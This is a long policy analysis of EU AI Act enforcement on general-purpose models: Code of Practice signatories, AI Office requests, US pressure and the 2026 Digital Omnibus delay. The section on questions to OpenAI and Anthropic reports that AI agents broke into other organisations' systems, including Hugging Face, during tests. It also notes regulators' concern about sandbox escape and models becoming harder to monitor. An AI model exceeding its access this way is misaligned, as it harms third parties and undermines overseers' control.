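OpenAI said it would sign because it saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, The Decoder reports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. Smith also said Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. He talked more about relations with the regulator than about the rules, although Microsoft had commented on the drafts and so knew most of what the documents would contain.

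Mistral had recently asked the EU to delay the whole Act for two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed all three chapters of the Code. Signing is therefore poor evidence that a company supports the Act.

xAI accepted the safety chapter, with its requirement for outside evaluation, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It still has every duty in Article 53, and must show the Commission by other means that it documents its models and has a copyright policy.

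### What a signature changes

Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission explains in its answers on the signing process that it will then focus on whether they follow the code. For example, an AI Office official might check how OpenAI tested a new model. Article 55 requires evaluation using state-of-the-art methods, a phrase that the official and OpenAI's lawyers could argue about for months. Because OpenAI signed, the official can start by checking whether the company met the code's more detailed requirements.

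The Commission also promises to trust signatories more because they are open about the measures they take. If a company signed in the summer of 2025 but needed time to implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it adjust. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version, so they aren't bound in advance to stricter terms.

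Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in a code of practice when it sets the amount. The article does not fix a discount, so nobody will know how much difference signing makes until the Commission fines a signatory.

Signing also gives companies that want to keep shaping the rules a place on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises the taskforce's meeting of 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how studying the way people use a model can be part of monitoring it after release. It also reminded signatories to publish information about their web crawlers, so that rightsholders can find out how the crawlers treat opt-outs.

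The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. The company can argue that its model would then add little danger, but if every developer reasons this way, each release lowers the standard for the next. The AI Office said companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards on evidence and procedure. The Office will have to decide what counts as exceptional, and signatories can regularly give their views through the taskforce.

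### What Meta has to show instead

A company that has not signed must tell the AI Office what it does to comply and explain why that is enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the code. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and access to their models, including detailed questions about each modification, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

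Suppose Meta releases a new model well above the computing threshold for systemic risk, so that both Article 53 and Article 55 apply. Meta's gap analysis might include the following:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the code specifies | What Meta could argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluation with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Outside evaluators, unless the company qualifies for an exemption | Its own testers meet the standard, and the Act does not require outside ones |
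| Risks | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Four named risks for every model, and a search for others | A different selection fits this model better |
| Copyright | A policy that respects rightsholders' opt-outs | Crawlers that obey robots.txt; no scraping of recognised piracy sites | Its own policy protects opt-outs just as well |

Meta has a good legal argument on testing, because the articles of the Act do not mention outside evaluators. But it might still face an outside evaluation even if it won that argument. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has received is insufficient. The Office can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Office would then choose Meta's evaluators, whereas signatories choose their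 own.

The gap analysis also makes the code a standard for companies that rejected it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is his interpretation of the requests, not an official statement of the law.

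Refusing still has advantages for Meta, which has made no promises beyond the Act. It can contest any demand on the law alone, and it has enough lawyers to do so. A company with twenty employees would probably spend more on writing its own justification for every measure than on following the code.

### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to correct a problem, and have a model withdrawn from the market. If a provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

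The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% is more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6%. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to provide information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

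The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. These questions cover the parts of the safety chapter that companies had fought over, and signatories now have to explain what they do in practice.

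More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The September list of signatories had only 22 companies, even counting xAI, so at least nine of the companies questioned were not on it. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many summaries lacked detail and that some developers had published none.

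The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the last group can report a model maker whose technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity is inadequate. A twenty-person firm with a CV-screening tool can use this channel if its supplier withholds information that Article 53 entitles it to, though it may be afraid to report a supplier it depends on.

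### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. In October Virkkunen said that both companies had received requests for information, and that several Chinese firms had received binding requests too (agency report in Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). The Chinese firms had not signed the Code, but the AI Office could still require information from them.

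*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission may struggle to go beyond asking questions. Lawyers told the press that the Act's research exemption covers testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of that limit. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before release, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development and requires adequate security. The exemption would be hard to claim for a model that was already on the market when the company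 tested it. For an unreleased model, the lawyers have the stronger argument, even though an agent that breaks into another company's systems does the same damage whether or not its model has been released.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

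### Whether enforcement is too slow

Critics said the EU was reacting too slowly even before it had enforcement powers. When OpenAI's agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained that Europe had answered with "silence". Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei reportedly said the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but Benifei could still be right if the notice came after the post.

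In the autumn, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, criticised the Commission more broadly. He said in an interview that its working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The Commission has not been slow so far by its usual standards. It sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Christoph points out that under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. But an AI developer may release several new models in a year, so a decision on one of them could come after most users have moved on.

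Staffing is a more serious problem. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the AI Office to focus its few staff on the developers with the most capable models. The August requests did that in part, because only some developers got the safety questions.

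The Commission has mostly answered its critics by saying that it is already enforcing the law and prefers to talk first. The official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means outsiders can't see what the AI Office asked those companies or what they answered.

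In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French organisation CeSIA, joined by two members of Parliament and several researchers, sent an open letter to EU leaders. They called on the Commission to go beyond dialogue and follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' figures on computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office took a step in this direction when it asked experts, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for advice on "embedded" evaluations of the most capable models. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

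### Why companies signed a code they had criticised

Companies seem to have signed because it was less risky than refusing. Signing is free, and a company can withdraw later. A company that refuses has to compare itself with the code anyway, and may face more questions. Most of the leading developers had already published safety documents and tested their models before the code existed, so signing added less work for them than it would have for a newcomer. This could also explain why companies with very different views of the law, such as Anthropic and Mistral, both signed.

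Signing offers only limited protection, though. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the full Code, and they were the two companies that Virkkunen named in October. Signing may have won them gentler treatment at first, since the AI Office initially accepted voluntary submissions of documents, but they still received formal requests once something had gone wrong.

Some companies may also have signed because they had already softened the text. Google and Microsoft had got discrimination moved off the list of compulsory risks, and the final code had no checks on purchased datasets. Both changes made signing less burdensome. They can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was offered the same text and refused, and xAI turned down the copyright chapter even after rightsholders had lost several of their demands. The companies that signed also accepted a requirement for outside evaluation that industry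 had tried to make optional.

That requirement is the best evidence that signing involves a real commitment. Signatories also have to decide who inside the company answers for the risks. But how much this changes depends largely on the company's own judgement. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that providers partly set themselves. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would let others compare the results while leaving companies free to choose.

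Until something like that exists, two companies can follow the same code and still have quite different ideas of what a safe model is. The Commission has not published the answers to the August requests, which would help show how the companies differ, particularly in how much access outside evaluators get.

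## Pressure on the EU from the United States government

The European Commission published its first list of the code's signatories on 1 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration responded by accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta had just refused and could still do business in Europe, so "forcing" was too strong a word. But companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office, so they have reason to feel pressured.

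A company that dislikes a foreign law can ask its own government to treat the law as a trade barrier or a security problem. If officials agree, they can raise it with the Commission or national governments in a letter, a speech or a trade negotiation. Unlike a company, they can offer or threaten to withhold benefits such as lower tariffs and shared intelligence. This lobbying is also hard for Europeans to trace, because the EU's transparency register doesn't cover a company's meetings with officials in Washington.

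Some companies also raised geopolitics in meetings in Brussels. Documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Microsoft asked for a meeting days after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, to discuss where the law left Europe between the United States and China, "where AI is less regulated". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later told Commission President Ursula von der Leyen that the transatlantic relationship on responsible AI had become even more important since Russia's attack on Ukraine. That argument can carry more weight when American officials make it, because the United States helps defend Europe.

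### The 2022 non-paper

In the autumn of 2022, the US government sent European officials its objections to the Czech presidency's draft of the Act in the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). Its arguments about general-purpose AI were close to those that companies and trade associations were making to the EU in the same months.

| Subject | US government | Companies and associations |
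|---|---|---|
| Whether model makers can comply | "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" | Google: "difficult or impossible to meet in practice"; BSA: "virtually impossible" |
| What model makers know | They may have "limited visibility" of later uses | Microsoft: nobody can comply without knowing a tool's purpose |
| Who should be responsible | Separate the original maker's duties from those of users who build high-risk AI | Google: distinguish better between "users, deployers and providers" |
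| What the EU should do | Reconsider how the draft divides responsibilities | BSA: reject the proposals on general-purpose AI |

The similarity shows that the government had adopted the industry's main argument, but not how. EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that much of the non-paper followed feedback Washington had sent to EU lawmakers in March 2022. That was four months before Google's paper and six before BSA's statement, so officials can't have taken the whole document from either. The passage on general-purpose AI could be newer, because it responds to articles that France did not propose until May.

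Companies had other ways to influence the American position. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired a commission that advised the US government on AI, and its members included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft discussed "the EU and US position" on the draft with the head of the European Commission's digital department in July 2021, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, so it was following its government's views more than a year before the non-paper. The government also had its own reason to object, since most of the companies that would have to comply were American.

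Much of the non-paper concerns the US government's own affairs. Officials warned that many US agencies would probably stop sharing information with European authorities if the Act might expose the agencies' methods. They wanted a wider exemption for cooperation between governments, a role for "like-minded" countries in the Act's advisory bodies, and room for American technical standards. They also asked the EU to let film-makers disclose deepfakes in the credits instead of in captions. Officials could have made most of these requests without prompting from software companies.

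Corporate Europe Observatory calls the non-paper "an unusually overt display of interference". But governments comment on each other's draft laws fairly often, and the US government welcomed several of the Czech changes in the non-paper. Only the threat about sharing information goes beyond ordinary comment.

It is hard to tell whether the non-paper changed anything, partly because accounts of its date differ. Corporate Europe Observatory says the US government shared it with the Czech presidency in September. EURACTIV says it is dated October and went to selected officials in some capitals and the Commission. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) records that on 23 September the Czechs had circulated a draft that left the detailed duties for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act. The non-paper treats changes to the articles on general-purpose AI as still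 to come. If the US government sent it in October, it was objecting to rules that the Czechs had already softened.

The Americans had another chance to make their case on 5 December, when the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, was due to meet in Washington. CEPA's *US and Europe look set to clash over artificial intelligence* described AI as potentially one of the main areas of that cooperation. In a joint roadmap agreed that month, the two sides acknowledged that they might differ on who should be responsible for assessing risks. On 6 December EU ministers adopted the Council of the EU's position, which still covered general-purpose AI.

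The US government also did not get the changes it wanted on trade secrets. It asked the EU to remove the duty to help other providers in cases where helping meant disclosing confidential information, and to have model makers paid for anything they did disclose. A twenty-person firm building a CV-screening tool might then have had to buy the information it needed to comply with the law. The final Act protects trade secrets but gives model makers no right to charge for the information they must give their customers.

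The US got more of what it wanted on the definition of AI, which US officials thought still covered simple programs built from hand-written rules. The Council's final text narrowed the definition, but the Czechs had already started doing so with support from AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe (*AI Act updated position*, 2022). The US non-paper may have encouraged them to continue.

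### What developers asked of Washington in 2025

The Trump administration asked for comments in early 2025 on a planned AI Action Plan. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, notes that the biggest American developers did not all want the same things and differed a good deal on foreign rules.

Google made the broadest request. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it asked the US government to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers" and to put strong digital trade rules into future trade agreements. It suggested giving the State and Commerce departments more resources to deter foreign governments from restricting American AI developers. It also argued that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. The short summary on Google's blog also includes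 the request to combat foreign barriers.

Google sent its submission on 13 March, two days after the third draft of the Code of Practice came out. Its only explicit complaint about the EU in the submission was about disclosure. Google wanted the US government to oppose rules that would make developers reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards, and it cited the EU as considering overly broad requirements. It accepted that developers should tell their customers how they trained their models where the customers need this to comply with the law, which is close to what Article 53 requires.

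Google repeated its 2022 argument that a model's developer can often see little or nothing of how customers use it. It also made a newer proposal, "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and other countries would accept the result, so that the developer could "test once, run everywhere".

Under Google's plan, if the US Commerce Department tested whether a new Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, the EU would accept the finding and not require another government test. There is a good case for this, because governments have secret knowledge of such weapons that few private evaluators can match, and repeating the work in every country would be wasteful. But Google wanted the American evaluations to be voluntary and limited to national security. The EU's code also requires signatories to assess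 manipulation and loss of control, so an American test would cover only some of what the AI Office needs to know.

OpenAI (2025) focused on copyright. It asked the US government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI firms, and to find out whether other countries were restricting those firms' access to data. It complained that the EU's opt-outs for rightsholders make access to training material less predictable, and that this hurts small developers most. It also argued that Chinese developers would ignore such rules, and that American developers would fall behind while rightsholders gained little.

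The submission asked the US government to encourage "pro-growth" safety rules abroad and to represent American companies in standards bodies, but not to fight the AI Act as a whole. OpenAI's complaint about the EU's approach to AI regulation was that some American states were copying it. Four months later OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, including the chapter that commits signatories to respecting the opt-outs. The company was asking the US government to resist a rule while preparing to comply with it in Europe. This is common in lobbying, but it makes the claim that the rule threatens American leadership seem a little overstated.

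Anthropic (2025) asked for nothing on the EU's rules or any other foreign AI regulation. It wanted the US government to get better at testing powerful models, and thought the law should require developers to test for national security risks if evidence showed those risks were serious. Other countries come up mostly as places where smugglers might divert American chips to China. Anthropic had other ways to lobby on the AI Act, so its silence here doesn't prove that it liked the law.

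Meta did not publish its submission but gave a copy to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* describes the submission as mostly about keeping open models free of export controls. Meta also wanted President Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Platformer mentions no request about European rules.

Meta's Joel Kaplan had already made that appeal in public at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when he said that if a country discriminated against a company, the company should raise it with its "home government". *Meta Will Escalate Any Concerns of Unfair E.U. Regulation to Trump* (Jackson, 2025) reports that he also indicated that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. He did so a month before the third draft and five months before the final text, so Meta seems to have already doubted that any version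 would suit it.

### Vance's speech, the letter on the code and the trade talks

Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and asked Europe for regulation that would not "strangle" the industry, according to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. He singled out two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law. Google and OpenAI quoted the speech approvingly in their submissions a month later.

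The US government's most direct intervention on general-purpose AI came in April, when its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft Code of Practice. In February, Meta's Joel Kaplan had called an earlier draft's requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Google's Kent Walker had called the code a "step in the wrong direction". The government was taking up a complaint that two large American companies had already made in public, though this doesn't show that either company asked for the letter.

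A White House memorandum in February 2025 raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations, but it was mainly about laws other than the AI Act. Trump had said that January that the EU's treatment of Apple, Google and Meta was "a form of taxation". Jackson puts Meta's fines under European competition and data protection law at more than €2 billion. The Commission could not fine anyone under the AI Act's general-purpose rules until August 2026, so complaints about fines in 2025 had to be about other laws.

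The EU and the United States reached an outline trade deal in July 2025 and published a joint statement on 21 August. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large websites pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement did not mention the AI Act. Its main reference to AI was the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

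Days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or laws on digital services and markets. He did not mention AI rules, but losing access to American chips would have badly hurt European AI developers. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies in retaliation for the EU's treatment of American ones. The dispute was mostly about laws other than the AI Act, but the listed possible targets included Mistral, which had spent two years arguing against parts of the act.

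The phrase "digital trade barriers" is vague enough that American negotiators could later apply it to the AI Act. The threats may also have made European officials more careful about every technology law. But a threat over the Digital Services Act isn't evidence of a demand to change the AI Act's Article 53, though campaigners and officials sometimes treat the two as the same.

### Whether the pressure changed the AI rules

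The Commission said publicly that it made its own decisions. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, said that resistance from Meta would not delay rulings on whether the company had complied with EU law, and that the Americans should negotiate and not resort to "bullying". Henna Virkkunen, who addressed AI more directly, said that the Commission was softening some of its rules, but not because of pressure from US officials.

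Virkkunen spoke after the Commission had decided to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation. GZERO Media suggests that criticism from Washington and Silicon Valley may have had an effect. The Commission adopted the work programme containing the withdrawal on the day of Vance's speech, so the speech can't have caused it, but the Commission may still have been anticipating what the new administration wanted. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Many European companies had also opposed the proposal.

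The Code of Practice is a better test of the American letter's influence, because the letter arrived between the third draft in March and the final text in July. The final version was easier on model makers in one respect, as it dropped the measure on checking datasets bought from other companies. Google and Microsoft had been asking for weaker checks on datasets since the second draft, so that change probably owed more to them than to the letter. The final version also kept compulsory outside evaluation, gave more weight to fundamental rights than the March draft had, and tightened the rule against scraping piracy sites.

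The strongest evidence that the pressure failed is that the EU kept to its schedule. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, between the outline trade deal and the joint statement, when the Commission had strong reason to avoid antagonising Washington and a postponement would have been an easy concession to offer. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, as planned, and soon used them to question American developers.

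The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 applied mainly to high-risk systems and left the core duties on model makers in place. European companies had also wanted a delay. American influence is hard to judge when Washington asks for something that companies such as Airbus and Mistral also want, because either side could have persuaded the Commission.

American pressure may have more effect on enforcement, where it would be much harder to detect. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the general-purpose rules, but that could simply be because its staff is small and its powers are new. A first fine on an American developer would show more clearly how willing the Commission is to risk a trade dispute over the AI Act.

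### After the November 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly, according to surveys, because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU responded by renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report. EU officials hoped that a weaker Trump and a backlash against technology companies would make an agreement more likely. The EU had been warning that competition was leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing, but had so far failed to win Trump over.

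Von der Leyen saw the new Congress as a chance for talks on worldwide AI rules, though she expected the talks to be slow. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing such rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and will probably happen again. Hugging Face is based in New York, so American lawmakers have a reason to cooperate that has little to do with trade.

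The EU used to defend its own rules against the US government and is now asking it to agree to common ones. A friendlier Congress could hold hearings or pass a law on the most capable models, which would weaken the complaint that only Europe burdens their developers. Congress can do less about the US government's pressure on the EU, because its new members don't take office until January 2027 and the president, who can veto its bills, will still direct trade negotiations and the US mission in Brussels until January 2029.

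## The Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act, 2025–2026

In 2025 the US government objected to Europe's technology laws, and many of Europe's own companies asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act. In 2026 the EU granted them a long delay for high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

National governments were already discussing a delay in June 2025. Poland suggested a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month the Commission said it was open to pausing the law if the tools companies needed to comply were not ready in time (MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025)).

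On 3 July a group of European chief executives published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, hosts the letter on its website. Press reports at the time counted 40 to 50 signatories, and the list has since grown to 58. It includes the heads of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies. Only a few signatories, such as Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, run companies that develop general-purpose models.

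The executives blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" for holding back European industry. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025. They complained that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models had still not come out. That was a fair complaint on 3 July, but the Commission published the code a week later, and a two-year pause would have delayed those duties until August 2027. The executives also hoped to use the extra time to change the law, through "further simplification of the new rules".

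*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Google and some other companies had made a smaller request, for a grace period to comply with the code. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said officials were discussing when companies should have to implement the code, possibly by the end of 2025. But the Commission refused a general postponement of the Act at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

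Trade associations kept asking for the AI Act to be delayed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes several of their submissions on the Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, wanted the Act delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes of practice or standards were available. For general-purpose models, this would have meant a delay until at least July 2026, a year after the code of practice was published. DigitalEurope asked for a similar delay, but only for high-risk systems. Meta wanted the EU to pause the "implementation and enforcement" of the Act while it made "meaningful reforms".

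Google's quoted request on the AI Act was for developers of any AI system or general-purpose model to be able to use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The analysis quotes Microsoft only on data protection and cookies, and does not quote OpenAI.

### Late standards

The best argument for a delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't specify how to measure it or how often the tool may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. Without a standard, which can set out a method, a twenty-person firm with a CV-screening tool would have to invent its own and defend it to a regulator, and might then have to redo the work when the standard came out. A large company can afford to do this twice, so the lack of standards hurt small firms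 most.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU accepted this argument in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In the preamble, they also blame delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products. Keeping the August 2026 date, they write, would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". Some of the delay was therefore the governments' fault, and making companies pay for it would have been unfair.

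The argument supports the companies' request for more time but not their request to remove duties. It is much weaker for general-purpose models, because their developers had the Code of Practice from July 2025.

Making a law wait for standards is also risky, because companies' own employees do much of the writing. If the rules can't start until the standards are finished, some of the people writing them have a reason to work slowly. Nobody has shown that anyone stalled on purpose, but the risk affected how the EU could sensibly design a delay.

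### From the proposal to the deal

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, with the rules starting once the Commission had confirmed that the necessary standards and other tools were available. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) also describes a plan to extend some exemptions for small companies to slightly larger ones. CCIA and DigitalEurope had also wanted the delay tied to standards, but with no latest date for the rules to start.

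The Council and Parliament replaced the link to standards with fixed dates, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Companies can plan for a fixed date, and nobody can postpone it by working slowly on a standard. But if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027. The law requires the Commission to have the necessary support ready "in due time", which it failed to do the first time.

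The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped to agree in late April, but disagreed about products that other EU safety laws already cover. They reached a deal on 7 May. Member states' ambassadors approved it six days later, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

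| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
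| The same marking, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

(The Council's timeline calls the extra time for marking three months, cut from the six in the proposal. The law's preamble correctly counts four.)

The delay to the high-risk rules may have effects that last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design. The delay therefore gives companies more time to qualify. If the firm launches its CV-screening tool in November 2027, it can still sell it to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Software companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon. Companies that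 want to keep it have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make their tools fairer.

The firm also benefits because the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies that are not tied to larger ones use a simpler version of the required quality management system. The Act had allowed this only for companies with fewer than ten employees.

Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, said the deal would help companies by cutting recurring administrative costs. Critics said Europe was caving in to Big Tech, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026). The European Commission argued in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the changes made the Act easier to implement while keeping its benefits for society and safety.

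That claim is hard to check because the Commission never published an impact assessment for the proposal. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objects to this and to the lack of adequate public consultation, and argues that the Commission went far beyond the technical changes it had announced. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* adds that foreign companies dominate the market, so it is unclear why weaker rules would mainly help European ones. The approaching August deadline explains some of the hurry but not the permanent changes in the proposal, since a short law moving the dates would have solved the problem with standards.

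### What changed for model makers

The Omnibus did not amend Articles 53 or 55, which contain the main duties on general-purpose models. For OpenAI, Google and Mistral, the biggest change concerned who supervises the products they build on those models.

The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office supervises both. It would also supervise a hiring tool that Google built on Gemini. The twenty-person firm builds its tool on someone else's model, so it still answers to a national authority. Microsoft would also answer to one for most products it built on OpenAI's models, because the two companies do not belong to the same group.

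Exceptions apply to products covered by other safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

This arrangement benefits large developers because they deal with one regulator that already knows their models and do not have to explain the same product to authorities in several countries. The AI Office also gets the power to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, order access to a system and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can add a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

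The AI Office was already short of staff and now risks having too much to do, because it has to supervise widely used products as well as the models behind them. A national authority that suspects a problem with ChatGPT can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The law calls for "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations. None of the industry submissions that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote asked for this transfer of supervision.

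The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Act to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council of the EU reasoned that codes have only limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. This helps Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice, because the Commission has one fewer way to give the code something closer to the force of law.

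Another amendment increases the burden on model makers. Under Article 25, a company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. The new wording expressly includes suppliers of AI models, and companies can now be fined for breaking this rule. In 2022 DigitalEurope had wanted companies to divide up the work by contract. The law now requires a contract, which must enable the provider of the high-risk system to comply fully.

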